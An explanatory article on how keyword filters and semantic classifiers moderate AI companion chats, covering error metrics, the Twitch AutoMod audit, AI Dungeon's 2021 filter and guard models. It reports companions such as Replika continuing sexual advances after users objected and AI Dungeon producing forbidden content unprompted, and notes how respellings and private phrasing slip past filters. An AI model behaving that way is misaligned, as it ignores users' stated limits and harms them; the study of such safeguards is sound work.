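# Keyword filters and semantic classifiers as safeguards for AI companions

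## AI companions, their content rules and the points where messages are checked

An AI companion is a chatbot that keeps up a personalised character and a continuing relationship with its user. Companies offer these chatbots as friends, romantic partners, mentors or characters in a story. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) reports that Replika, an app from the company Luka, had more than 10 million registered users in October 2024. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) cites figures showing that Character.AI, where users write characters for one another, had over 20 million monthly users at that time. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8 percent had used an AI companion, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* from eSafety, Australia's online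 safety regulator.

The operators of these services set rules on what users may not request and what companions may not produce. People could not read every message, so software does most of the checking. A keyword filter flags text that contains words or patterns from a fixed list. A semantic classifier is a trained model that scores text by its meaning. Both are harder to use well here than on most websites because operators generally want to allow threats made by a villain in a story and messages about death from a grieving user.

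### The parts of a companion service

Replika gives each user one private companion. On Character.AI and JanitorAI, any user can write a character and publish it for others to talk to, and a single site can list hundreds of thousands of them. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) make the same distinction in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, leaving Replika out of their sample of character platforms. The difference matters a great deal for safety checks because on a public platform the person who wrote the character and the person talking to it are often strangers, and the operator wrote neither the character nor the user's messages.

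Both kinds of service run on a language model, a program that continues the text it is given. The model retains nothing between messages, so the service assembles a new input for it at every turn. Most of what the user experiences as a personality comes from that input.

The operator supplies the system prompt, a set of standing instructions on role, tone and limits. The character definition sets the companion's name, personality, backstory and relationship to the user. According to JanitorAI's *The Basics*, creators on that platform fill in a personality box, an optional scenario and an opening message, whose style most models then follow. The character's public page also has a biography, but the model never receives it, so a moderator who reads only the biography does not see the text that shapes the character's behavior. Character.AI allows definitions of up to 32,000 characters of text,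 but only 4 percent of the companions in Lee and Joseph's sample had one. Most creators there write only a greeting and a short description.

Stored memories carry facts from one session to the next. Replika describes memories that the user can see, add and delete, and a deeper layer that draws on patterns in the whole conversation history. The bundle also includes the recent chat, up to a limit. JanitorAI's *Tokens* gives a limit of 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for the site's own model (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Personality, scenario and saved memory use part of the limit at every turn, and once the chat fills the rest, the oldest messages drop out without warning. This can remove a boundary that the user stated on the first evening, but not a line in the character definition.

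Users can also choose settings. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists friend, romantic partner, sibling and mentor as relationship options, of which only friend is free.

Some users assemble their own companions. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which includes an interview study, documents people who keep a companion's memory in their own files and run timers that call the model when nobody has written anything. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who try to move a companion from one service to another using character summaries, chat logs and saved memories. The new operator may then receive the history of a long relationship as a block of pasted text.

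### What the content rules cover

Some material is off limits to everyone, especially sexual material about children. eSafety notes that under Australian law this includes written and AI-generated material as well as photographs. JanitorAI's *Characters & Personas* forbids underage personas in any roleplay and also forbids sexual or romantic content between blood relatives.

Other material, mainly pornography, is lawful for adults but off limits to children. Operators restrict it differently. Character.AI filters explicit content for all users. It filtered more strictly for minors, and in November 2025 it barred them from open-ended chat. Chai and Chub AI, two smaller services, let users turn explicit content on or off. An age rule works only if the operator knows the user's age. eSafety questioned these three companies and Nomi about their practices between July and September 2025, and none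 had robust age checks.

A message about suicide calls for a supportive reply rather than a block, since the person writing may be in danger and a bare refusal doesn't direct them to help. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), requires operators to keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) sets out a response for its chatbot Pi: acknowledge the distress, encourage the user to seek support, and point to local crisis services.

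Suicide can also be a subject of fiction. JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm* permits characters with suicidal thoughts in serious stories but forbids content that encourages suicide, glamorizes it or gives methods. The presence or absence of the word "suicide" is therefore not enough to determine which rule applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately and received a philosophical answer with no crisis contacts. One California bill would define a "credible crisis expression" by its context "rather than keyword detection alone", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

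### One message, five places to check it

Suppose a user writes "I want to disappear tonight" to a companion whose definition makes it an old school friend.

The earliest check happens when someone creates a character, before any user chats with it. The operator can examine the character's name, definition and picture, and reject, for instance, a character written as a child. This check takes few resources because it runs only when the character is created or edited, but it cannot cover what is said in later conversations.

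When the user presses send, an input check examines the message before the companion answers. If the check receives only that one line, nothing in the text separates a user in distress from a user who has spent an hour playing a runaway. A flag at this point can have several consequences besides a block. The service can show a crisis line or a warning, or it can hand the message to a different model with special training for such cases, as Chai told eSafety it does. (eSafety published the companies' own answers and did not test them.)

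If the message passes, the service adds it to the bundle and the model produces a reply. The safeguard at this point is the model's training. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, and they can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to decline certain requests. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi told eSafety that they also fine-tune on users' past conversations. This can bring harmful material from those conversations into later replies unless someone filters it out first, and all three reported some filtering.

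An output check examines the finished reply before the user sees it. It is the only check during a chat that can stop forbidden text the user didn't ask for. It matters even more when a timer starts the model, as in the home-built companions of *A Life of Its Own*, because there is then no user message to examine. The same problem arises in commercial apps such as Replika, which now advertises "proactive check-ins" in its App Store listing.

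Last, the operator can warn the user, suspend or ban the account, or report the user to the authorities. These actions come after the messages have been sent and depend on what the earlier checks recorded.

### Companions that break the rules unasked

Many users try to get forbidden content past these checks, but the companion can also introduce it. Tech Policy Press' *New research sheds light on AI companions* summarises a study that sorts Replika's part in harmful exchanges into four roles. The chatbot is a perpetrator when it generates harmful content directly, an instigator when it starts harmful behaviour without carrying it out, a facilitator when it supports behaviour the user began, and an enabler when it endorses that behaviour. Checking only user messages does little to stop harm in the first two roles.

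Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University in Philadelphia studied complaints of sexual harassment by the AI companion Replika. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the US Google Play Store, covering September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and used a sentiment model to keep the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour by the app. Human annotators read all the flagged reviews and removed 240, leaving 800 for the study. A review could fall under more than one heading.

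| What the review complained of | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that persisted despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual overtures leading to a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety measures that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the chat | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
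| Harassment without further detail | 317 | 39.6% |

These figures are shares of complaints, although Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes them as shares of users ("22% of users"), a far larger claim. Harassment complaints never exceeded 2.97 percent of a month's reviews, and reviews are a poor sample of users because people often write them when something has gone wrong. The study's timeline shows complaints peaking in December 2022, the month Replika extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Complaints fell markedly after Luka restricted erotic roleplay in response to an order from Italy's data protection authority. The timing suggests that product decisions strongly influenced the complaint rate, though app reviews cannot prove it.

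The 85 reviews about failed safety measures are the most relevant to how such checks work. These users had voted replies down, told the chatbot to stop, or picked a relationship setting that ruled out romance, but the advances continued. One had chosen the brother option for that reason. From other reviews, the researchers inferred that a simple keyword check reserved sexual topics for paying subscribers. One user could not bring up a personal problem because it was "somewhat sexual". If they are right, the app blocked that conversation but not the advances that users had refused.

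Afsaneh Razi, one of the study's authors, thinks the likely cause is training on user conversations without enough screening. That is plausible, but the reviews contain no evidence of how Luka trained its models. They also end in 2023, and Luka has changed the product a good deal since then.

### Counting the errors

A check can fail by flagging harmless text or by missing text that breaks the rules. The sorting step in the Drexel study used a classifier and has published counts, so it can serve as an example.

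Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 reviews, of which 800 broke the rules, a precision of 77 percent.

Recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the check flags, is unknown here because the annotators did not go through the 34,065 reviews that the model did not flag. This is common, since measuring recall requires someone to search all the unflagged items, while measuring precision only requires checking the flagged ones.

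The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check flags. If the model missed nothing, 34,305 reviews were harmless and it flagged 240 of them, a rate of 0.7 percent. Yet those 240 mistakes made up 23 percent of its flags. The two percentages are far apart because real complaints were rare, and the gap widens as the targeted content gets rarer. If 100 of 100,000 chat messages break a rule, a check with 90 percent recall and a false positive rate of 1 percent catches 90 of them but also flags 999 harmless messages, so about eleven in twelve flags are mistakes.

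F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is closer to the lower of the two. With the Drexel precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.9 would give an F1 of 0.83, and a recall of 0.5 would give 0.61. F1 does not count harmless items that the check correctly left alone.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A classifier that scores 0.9 on three common categories and 0.3 on a rare one has a macro-F1 of 0.75. The low score on the rare category could have almost no effect on the share of all items classified correctly.

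Attack success rate is the share of test dialogues in which the companion, together with any checks around it, shows the forbidden behaviour. It depends heavily on who wrote the dialogues and how hard they tried to provoke that behaviour, so a rate of 30 percent under attack does not mean that 30 percent of ordinary chats would show it. Wei and colleagues report a similar measure, the share of benchmark questions that drew an unsafe answer, which was 65.1 percent on 16 character platforms and 17.7 percent for ordinary language models.

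Such figures are scarce for the checks that companies actually run. eSafety asked its four companies for each tool's error rate, the share of its predictions that were wrong. Chub AI had no figures, and Nomi had no current ones. Chai answered with "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI replied that it measured precision and recall, among other things, and that its methods did not yield an error rate. An error rate would have been a weak guide anyway. If the 800 complaints were the only ones in the Drexel reviews, a program that flagged nothing would have had an error rate of only 2.3 percent.

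## How keyword filters work and what they miss

The keyword filter is the simplest of these checks. It searches each message for the entries on its list without estimating what the message means, which explains most of its strengths and weaknesses.

### From message to match

The program first normalises the text, which means removing differences that should not affect the result. It turns capitals into lower case, strips accents and extra spaces, and may convert look-alike symbols back into letters. Then it splits the text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation marks, and compares each word with the list.

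The comparison can be strict or loose. Exact matching on "kill" misses "killed" and "killing". Stemming catches those forms by removing common endings first, although a simple stemmer won't connect "shot" with "shoot". A pattern describes many strings in one formula, such as any form of "kill" with "myself" in the next three words, or a number followed by "years old". Substring matching is looser still. It finds the listed letters even inside other words, so "kill" also matches "skillet" and "painkiller". *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls this much more dangerous than searching for whole words.

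When the program finds a match, it can block the message, replace the word with asterisks or a milder term, or let the message through and flag it for another check. Some systems respond differently to different words. *EGS* (2026), a safety framework for educational chatbots, splits its list into severe and moderate terms by how strongly each is associated with unsafe text. It screens for the moderate terms only after a classifier has assessed the context.

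Lists have real advantages. A program can search for thousands of entries in a single pass over the text, on an ordinary processor, so the check costs very little and the user notices no delay. The same text gets the same verdict every time. If a user complains, a moderator can point to the entry responsible, and the operator can add or delete a term within minutes without retraining anything. An auditor can read the whole list, which nobody can do in any useful sense with the internal numbers of a trained model. (Publishing it is another matter, since users could then see which words to avoid.)

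Keyword lists therefore work well for strings with almost no innocent use, such as the address of a known abuse site, but most of the words that matter in companion chat are often used innocently.

### Five messages and a three-word list

Suppose an operator wants to catch users who may be about to harm themselves or someone else. The operator sets up a filter that matches the whole words "kill", "shoot" and "suicide", and five messages arrive.

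| Message | Listed word | Flag? | Needs action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll kill you if you finished the ice cream." | kill | Yes | No |
| "The knight draws his bow to shoot the dragon." | shoot | Yes | No |
| "My sister died by suicide in March and I still set a place for her." | suicide | Yes | No |
| "I've found someone to take the cat. Thank you for being kind to me. Goodbye." | none | No | Yes |
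| "I want to kill myself." | kill | Yes | Yes |

The filter flags four messages and is right about one, so its precision is 25 percent. It catches one of the two messages that need action, so its recall is 50 percent. It also flags all three harmless messages, so its false positive rate is 100 percent. These messages were chosen to be hard, and the false positive rate in ordinary chat would be much lower. The grieving user deserves a kind reply, and a crisis warning in its place could easily seem cold.

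An operator might try to repair the list. Deleting "suicide" stops the filter from flagging the grieving user and raises precision to 33 percent, but the filter then misses anyone who writes "I keep thinking about suicide". Adding "goodbye" catches the fourth message and raises recall to 100 percent, but it also flags anyone who says goodbye for the night. Replacing "kill" with "kill myself" stops the filter from flagging the ice cream joke, but the filter still flags "I could kill myself for missing that concert" and misses "I want to end it".

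A keyword filter flags any message that contains at least one entry on its list, so a new entry can add flags but never remove one. Recall and the number of false alarms therefore rise or stay the same. Deleting an entry or adding an exception for a harmless phrase lowers both or leaves them unchanged. Careful editing can still improve a bad list because some entries produce more correct flags per false alarm than others. For example, "kill myself" is a better entry than "kill". Once the worst entries are gone, though, the operator is mostly choosing between more missed messages and more false alarms.

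### The Scunthorpe problem

Mistakes of this kind are about as old as consumer internet access. In April 1996, RISKS Digest (1996), a forum on computer risks, reported that Doug Blackie had tried to register with the internet provider AOL from the English town of Scunthorpe. AOL's program refused the town's name, whose second to fifth letters spell an obscenity, but accepted "Sconthorpe". According to Smith's *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (2016), a spokeswoman told the local paper that AOL had "renamed the town in order not to cause offense" while its technicians worked on removing the block. Programmers have called this error the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

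Matching only whole words fixes the Scunthorpe problem, and so does adding an exception for the town's name. Companies have been slow to apply even these simple fixes. In 2016, twenty years after the AOL episode, Facebook let a band post about its Scunthorpe concert but would not let it advertise the show, according to Smith.

Another kind of error is harder to fix. In 2008 a news site's filter changed "gay" to "homosexual" throughout an Associated Press story about the sprinter Tyson Gay, so his name appeared as Tyson Homosexual. The filter had matched a whole, correctly spelled word, but its developers had not considered that the word could be a surname. They could add an exception for the sprinter, but someone would have to anticipate every other such name or wait for complaints.

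Fiction writers still have to work around keyword filters. Chaosium, a publisher of roleplaying games, has renamed Shub-Niggurath, a cosmic being from the *Call of Cthulhu* games, as Shub-Gorath. The second half of the old name begins like a racial slur, and the publisher cited both automated filters and comfort at the gaming table, according to Girdwood (2026), in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins*. A companion user who brings the older name into a roleplay gets no warning that a filter might block it.

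### Measured errors: the Twitch audit

The most detailed evidence here on error rates comes from live chat. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, which streamers on the video site Twitch use to moderate their viewers' comments. AutoMod uses machine learning rather than a plain word list. Twitch also seems to remove some messages before AutoMod receives them, apparently with a blocklist of slurs. The audit is relevant to keyword filters because the results suggest that AutoMod, too, depends heavily on individual words.

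Researchers opened private streams and had chatbots post over 107,000 comments from four datasets of hateful and harmless text. They set the filters for discrimination and slurs to maximum.

| Dataset | Content | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Text written to fool hate classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
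| Implicit Hate Corpus | Implicit hate from Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed up to 94 percent of implicit hate, which relies on stereotype or insinuation rather than slurs. On the DynaHate dataset, it flagged hateful and harmless comments at the same rate, so a flag was no evidence of hate. Nearly three quarters of the harmless DynaHate comments it flagged contained profanity. Across three of the datasets, about 90 percent of the hateful comments it missed contained no profanity.

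To test the role of slurs directly, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had passed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then caught all 110. It was right to catch them, and a slur does make a comment worse, but the originals were already hateful and AutoMod caught them only once the slurs were added. Raising the strictness setting helped little on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where recall rose from 5.3 percent at the lowest active level to 6.4 percent at the highest.

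For the opposite test, the team picked 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write harmless sentences around them. These were educational or encouraging, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod flagged 89.5 percent of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5 percent at the maximum. These percentages are far above the 16 percent in the table because every sentence contained a phrase chosen as likely to trigger the filter, so they describe the worst case rather than a typical viewer's experience.

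Blocklists can also protect some groups better than others. With AutoMod's filter for race and religion turned off, early removal of messages still accounted for 37.4 percent of the anti-Black hate that Twitch caught, but only 6.1 percent of the anti-Jewish hate and 8.6 percent of the anti-Muslim hate. This is probably because one anti-Black slur is so notorious that the blocklist includes several forms of it. AutoMod also recognised nearly every respelling of that slur tested, whereas respelling a wider set of 50 sensitive phrases cut their flag rate from 100 percent to 42 percent at best.

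None of these percentages applies directly to AI companions, because live chat on a public stream differs from a private conversation with a companion in length, audience and typical offences. Better performance on the same material is clearly possible, since seven general language models given Twitch's guidelines each caught at least 72 percent of the hateful comments in a comparable sample.

A keyword list also covers only the subjects its writers had in mind. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, with older filters for cleaning training data. One of those filters, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary from Shutterstock, removes any text that contains a listed term. Across 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, three guard models each gave between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe verdicts. About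 two thirds of one model's verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was built to detect. Some of the verdicts are surely wrong, since guard models also make mistakes, so the counts show where the two methods disagree, not how much harm the filters missed.

### AI Dungeon's filter and the trouble with fiction

In roleplay, violent and intimate words mostly describe things that happen to fictional characters, whereas a threat on Twitch is usually meant for a real person. A filter that looks for these words will therefore constantly flag roleplay. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from Latitude, had this problem in 2021. The player types an action and a language model continues the story, much as an AI companion does in roleplay.

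Early that year Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* gives the company's account of what followed. OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models, prohibited such content, and Latitude agreed with the prohibition. Latitude could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games, or build its own very quickly. It built its own, which it now describes as a "simple filter solution" that was "poorly executed".

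Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* calls this first version a blocklist and refers to keyword searches of players' private text, but Latitude spoke at the time of an automated system and a "model", so the exact design is uncertain. The errors were typical of word matching. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle was flagged right after a swear word. In another story, the game blocked the same player's character, a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, confirmed that these flags were errors. Other players posted screenshots of material that the filter should have caught but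 missed.

A rule that looks for a sign of childhood near a sign of sex would produce mistakes like these. Such a rule is more selective than one that matches a single word, and it is a natural choice for someone writing a filter in a hurry. But it only checks whether two terms appear close together, so it could count "8-year-old laptop" as a sign of childhood even though the age describes the laptop.

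The filter's errors were harmful because its first version banned accounts automatically, some of them wrongly, and Latitude's staff read flagged stories that players had thought were private. One player told Vice that they used the game to work through experiences of child sexual assault. Stories like that contain the very words such a filter looks for. Utah Business reported that the game's rating on the Google Play Store fell to 2.6 from a high of 4.8.

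Some of the banned players had not written the offending text, because the game could introduce forbidden content by itself. Members of the game's community discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune its model, and Latitude later found more in OpenAI's base model.

In August 2021, Latitude ended the manual reading of stories and announced that requests that tripped OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models instead of ending the game, although Techdirt notes that these models were slower. According to its guidebook, AI Dungeon now uses no flags or bans for private single-player stories and puts narrow limits on what the model may generate. The game produces several candidate replies to each action, and if one fails the filter, the player gets another. A false alarm therefore uses some extra computing time but goes unnoticed by the player, which makes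 a crude filter much more tolerable. This approach does not help with content the filter misses, and a companion service could not adopt all of it, because a user's own message may be what the safeguard needs to respond to.

### Private words and earlier turns

One difficulty in companion chat is private vocabulary, which a keyword list cannot easily cover. A user and a companion who talk every day can develop their own words, and stored memories keep those words in use. They might agree in the first week that "going to the lake" means dying. No general list would contain the phrase, and an operator who added it would flag ordinary holiday plans across the service. A list can also flag harmless phrases, as when a couple uses "I'll murder you" to start a tickling match.

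Keyword filters can also miss a message because much of its meaning may depend on earlier messages. If the companion asks "Are you thinking of ending your life?" and the user answers "Yes, tonight", a filter that receives only the answer has nothing to match. AutoMod has the same limitation. Shukla and colleagues sent it 100 hateful comments, and it blocked 35. When they sent the same comments again with 100 harmless ones in between, it blocked the same 35, and changing the order made no difference. The comments were unrelated posts, not a dialogue, so the test shows only that AutoMod judged each comment alone.

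Running a keyword filter over whole conversations instead of single messages does not help much. If one harmless message in a hundred contains one of the filter's words, and the messages are independent, a conversation of 200 harmless messages has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of containing at least one listed word. The filter would therefore flag most long conversations, which companion services are designed to provide.

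### Chai's safety score

A word list can also serve as a measuring instrument. Researchers at Chai, the companion company, used one that way in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). Their daily safety score is

s = (1/N) × Σ 1(wₙ ∈ V)

where N is the number of words in that day's conversations and V is a dictionary of "not safe for work" words. The term 1(wₙ ∈ V) equals 1 if the nth word is in the dictionary and 0 if it isn't, so s is simply the fraction of all words that are on the list, and a lower score counts as safer. The dictionary covers hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence, after the categories of OpenAI's moderation tool.

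Lu and colleagues report that the score improved markedly with major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. They reasonably call the score a proxy, but it can't support their conclusion that their model is safe to deploy in real-world settings.

One problem is that the score is divided by the total word count. If conversations grow from 500 words to 1,000 and the extra words are all small talk, the score halves even though the harmful content is unchanged. The score also falls if users who write explicit stories leave the service or switch to terms that aren't in the dictionary. The paper reports no comparison group that would separate these causes from the effect of the updates.

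Rare, serious harm barely changes the share of listed words. Chai had about 2 million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or about a billion words. Suppose the companion encouraged self-harm in 1,000 of those conversations, and each contained five listed words. Those 5,000 words would be 0.0005 percent of the day's total. If Chai eliminated all of these conversations, or if their number doubled, the change would be too small to distinguish from daily variation in swearing and flirting.

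The score can even get worse when a companion responds well. If the companion answers the fourth message in the example above with "Are you thinking about suicide?", it uses a listed word and the score worsens slightly. A harmful reply such as "I'll be waiting for you on the other side" contains no listed words. The score also counts consensual adult roleplay, which Chai lets users turn on, the same as a threat, so a drop may only mean that the chats contain less sex.

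A more direct measure would be the share of conversations in a random sample that human readers judge harmful. Lu and colleagues say that they examined randomly sampled conversations and that the latest models did well, but they give no figures.

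## How semantic classifiers judge meaning

A semantic classifier can score "kill" differently in a joke about ice cream and in a message from someone who plans to die, because the score depends on the surrounding words. Developers collect texts with labels such as "safe" or "self-harm" instead of writing a list of rules. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

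### From text to score

The classifier splits the message into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. At this point "kill" has the same vector in every message. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. After several layers, the vector for "kill" in "I'll kill you if you finished the ice cream" is quite different from the one in "I want to kill myself".

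To score the whole message, the classifier takes a single vector that stands for it, often the last token's. It multiplies each number in that vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum, z, can be any number, and the sigmoid function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 3 gives 0.95 and a z of −3 gives 0.05. The classifier has separate weights for each category, so a message can score high for both sexual content and threats. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the AI company Reflection that produces 14 independent scores in this way.

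Other classifiers must divide their confidence among competing labels. They use the softmax function:

scoreᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ))

Each of the k labels has its own z, and the scores always add up to 1. If z is 2 for "safe", 1 for "controversial" and 0 for "unsafe", the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One version of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses softmax to score these three labels, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

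Scores calculated from an earlier layer of a language model can be more accurate than scores from the last layer. Ovalle and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors from each layer of a 32-layer model. On harmful requests, the classifier at layer 18 scored 0.770 on a measure of detection at low false positive rates, compared with 0.696 at the final layer, probably because the final layers specialise in predicting the next word. The team cut off the last 14 layers, which also reduced the computation needed to run the model.

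In a long message, one alarming sentence can have little effect on the overall score. *EGS*, the framework for educational chatbots, therefore scores each sentence of a student's question separately and keeps the highest score. But this removes the context that can show a sentence is harmless, as when "I wanted to die" follows "My dad danced at my graduation."

### Thresholds and actions

A score has no effect until the operator sets a threshold and decides what happens above it. Below are the five messages from the keyword example, with invented scores for the need for action.

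| Message | Needs action? | Score | Flag at 0.3? | Flag at 0.5? | Flag at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream joke | No | 0.08 | No | No | No |
| Knight and dragon | No | 0.05 | No | No | No |
| Sister who died by suicide | No | 0.35 | Yes | No | No |
| Cat rehomed, "Goodbye" | Yes | 0.72 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I want to kill myself." | Yes | 0.97 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.3, two of the three flags are correct, so precision is 67 percent and recall is 100 percent. At 0.5, both are 100 percent. At 0.8, precision stays at 100 percent, but recall falls to 50 percent because the classifier misses the goodbye.

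The perfect result at 0.5 depends on the invented scores. If the grieving user's message had scored 0.75, no threshold could have flagged the goodbye at 0.72 without also flagging the grieving user's message. Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. Changing the order requires a better model or more information, such as the earlier messages in the chat.

The right threshold also depends on the action. Mistakenly showing a crisis line below the companion's normal reply is only a mild intrusion, so the operator can set a low threshold for it. Suspending an account should require a much higher one. *EGS* uses two thresholds, blocking questions that score above 0.92 and passing those that score 0.04 or less. For anything in between, it adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt on what to refuse, which risks to explain and what help to offer. The developers tried 100 values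 for each threshold and kept the pair with the best F1. F1 is a questionable target for a companion service, because missing a suicidal message is far worse than showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it.

Another approach is to limit the false positive rate first, as Ovalle and colleagues did by allowing each model they tested to flag at most 5 percent of safe items. Their own model caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests and 93.2 percent of harmful responses, while the next-best models caught about 66 percent of each. But in the earlier example of 100 violations among 100,000 messages, a 5 percent limit would allow up to 4,995 false alarms.

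### The main designs

The simplest design compares a new message with known examples. The operator stores examples of each kind of message, each as a single vector, and the program finds the stored vectors closest to that of the new message. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *OneShield* how NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia, matches user requests this way, and they point out that its success depends heavily on the reference examples. An operator can add an example in minutes, but two texts can have similar vectors because they share a subject, even if one describes a plan and the other a memory. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a refinement that first turns the content into a structured description and then retrieves similar past cases as precedents.

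A fine-tuned encoder learns a boundary between labels instead of searching for neighbours. Encoders such as Google's BERT and Microsoft's DeBERTa turn text into vectors but are not built to write replies. Developers take an encoder that has already learned general patterns of language and train it further on labelled messages, as the *EGS* team did with DeBERTa. Encoders are usually small and fast. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion for leading guard models. This encoder takes the category names as part of its input and scores all the categories in one pass.

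Meta released an early guard model in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The input contains the task, a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation and the required output format. The model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that apply. The probability of the first word serves as the score.

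The same Llama Guard model can classify either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, depending on its instructions. This is useful for companions because messages and replies often need different rules. Under Llama Guard's policy, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, a reply without links to health resources is a violation "even if entirely supportive", so many warm replies from a companion would fail.

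The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on over 1.19 million examples and gave it a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. An operator can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, the largest model's F1 was 68.9 percent in strict mode and 82.8 percent in loose mode. On another dataset, Aegis, it was 91.4 percent in strict mode and 76.0 percent in loose mode. The two datasets' makers had used different standards for what counts as unsafe. A guard model's F1 therefore depends partly on how closely its rules match those of the test, so a companion operator needs a test set labelled under its own rules.

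Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a text as input. An LLM judge uses a similar prompt but is a general language model not specially trained for the task.

| Design | Input | Output | Training data for the task | Cost per message | How to change the rules |
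|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to known examples | Message and stored examples | Closest examples | Often none, but needs good examples | Low | Add or delete examples |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Message, sometimes with category names | A score per category | Usually thousands of labelled texts | Low | Usually relabel and retrain |
| Guard model | Message or dialogue, usually with categories | A label, convertible to a score | About 10,000 to over a million labelled texts | Medium | Edit the categories if the model supports it |
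| Reasoning guard model | Policy and text | Reasoning and a verdict | Judgements under written policies | High | Edit the policy |
| LLM judge | Policy and text | A verdict, often with reasons | None | High | Edit the prompt |

Some models, such as Reflection's, fall between these rows. It is a language model whose developers replaced its text output with scores, and it needs no policy in its input because it learned the company's policy in training. On the company's own benchmark, its F1 on requests was 88.8 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model acting as a judge. The general models used about 5 to 14 times as much computation per item. The benchmark favours Reflection's model because most of the others received the policy only in the prompt. On ten public test sets, after the team removed items whose labels conflicted with the policy, the top reasoning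 model scored slightly higher than Reflection's.

### What it means to read a policy at run time

A traditional classifier never receives the content rules and, as OpenAI explains, has to infer them from examples that people labelled under those rules. If an operator decides that characters may discuss suicide in serious fiction but may never describe methods, staff have to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier. If the operator uses a guard model that reads the policy, staff only have to edit a paragraph, and the new rule applies from the next message.

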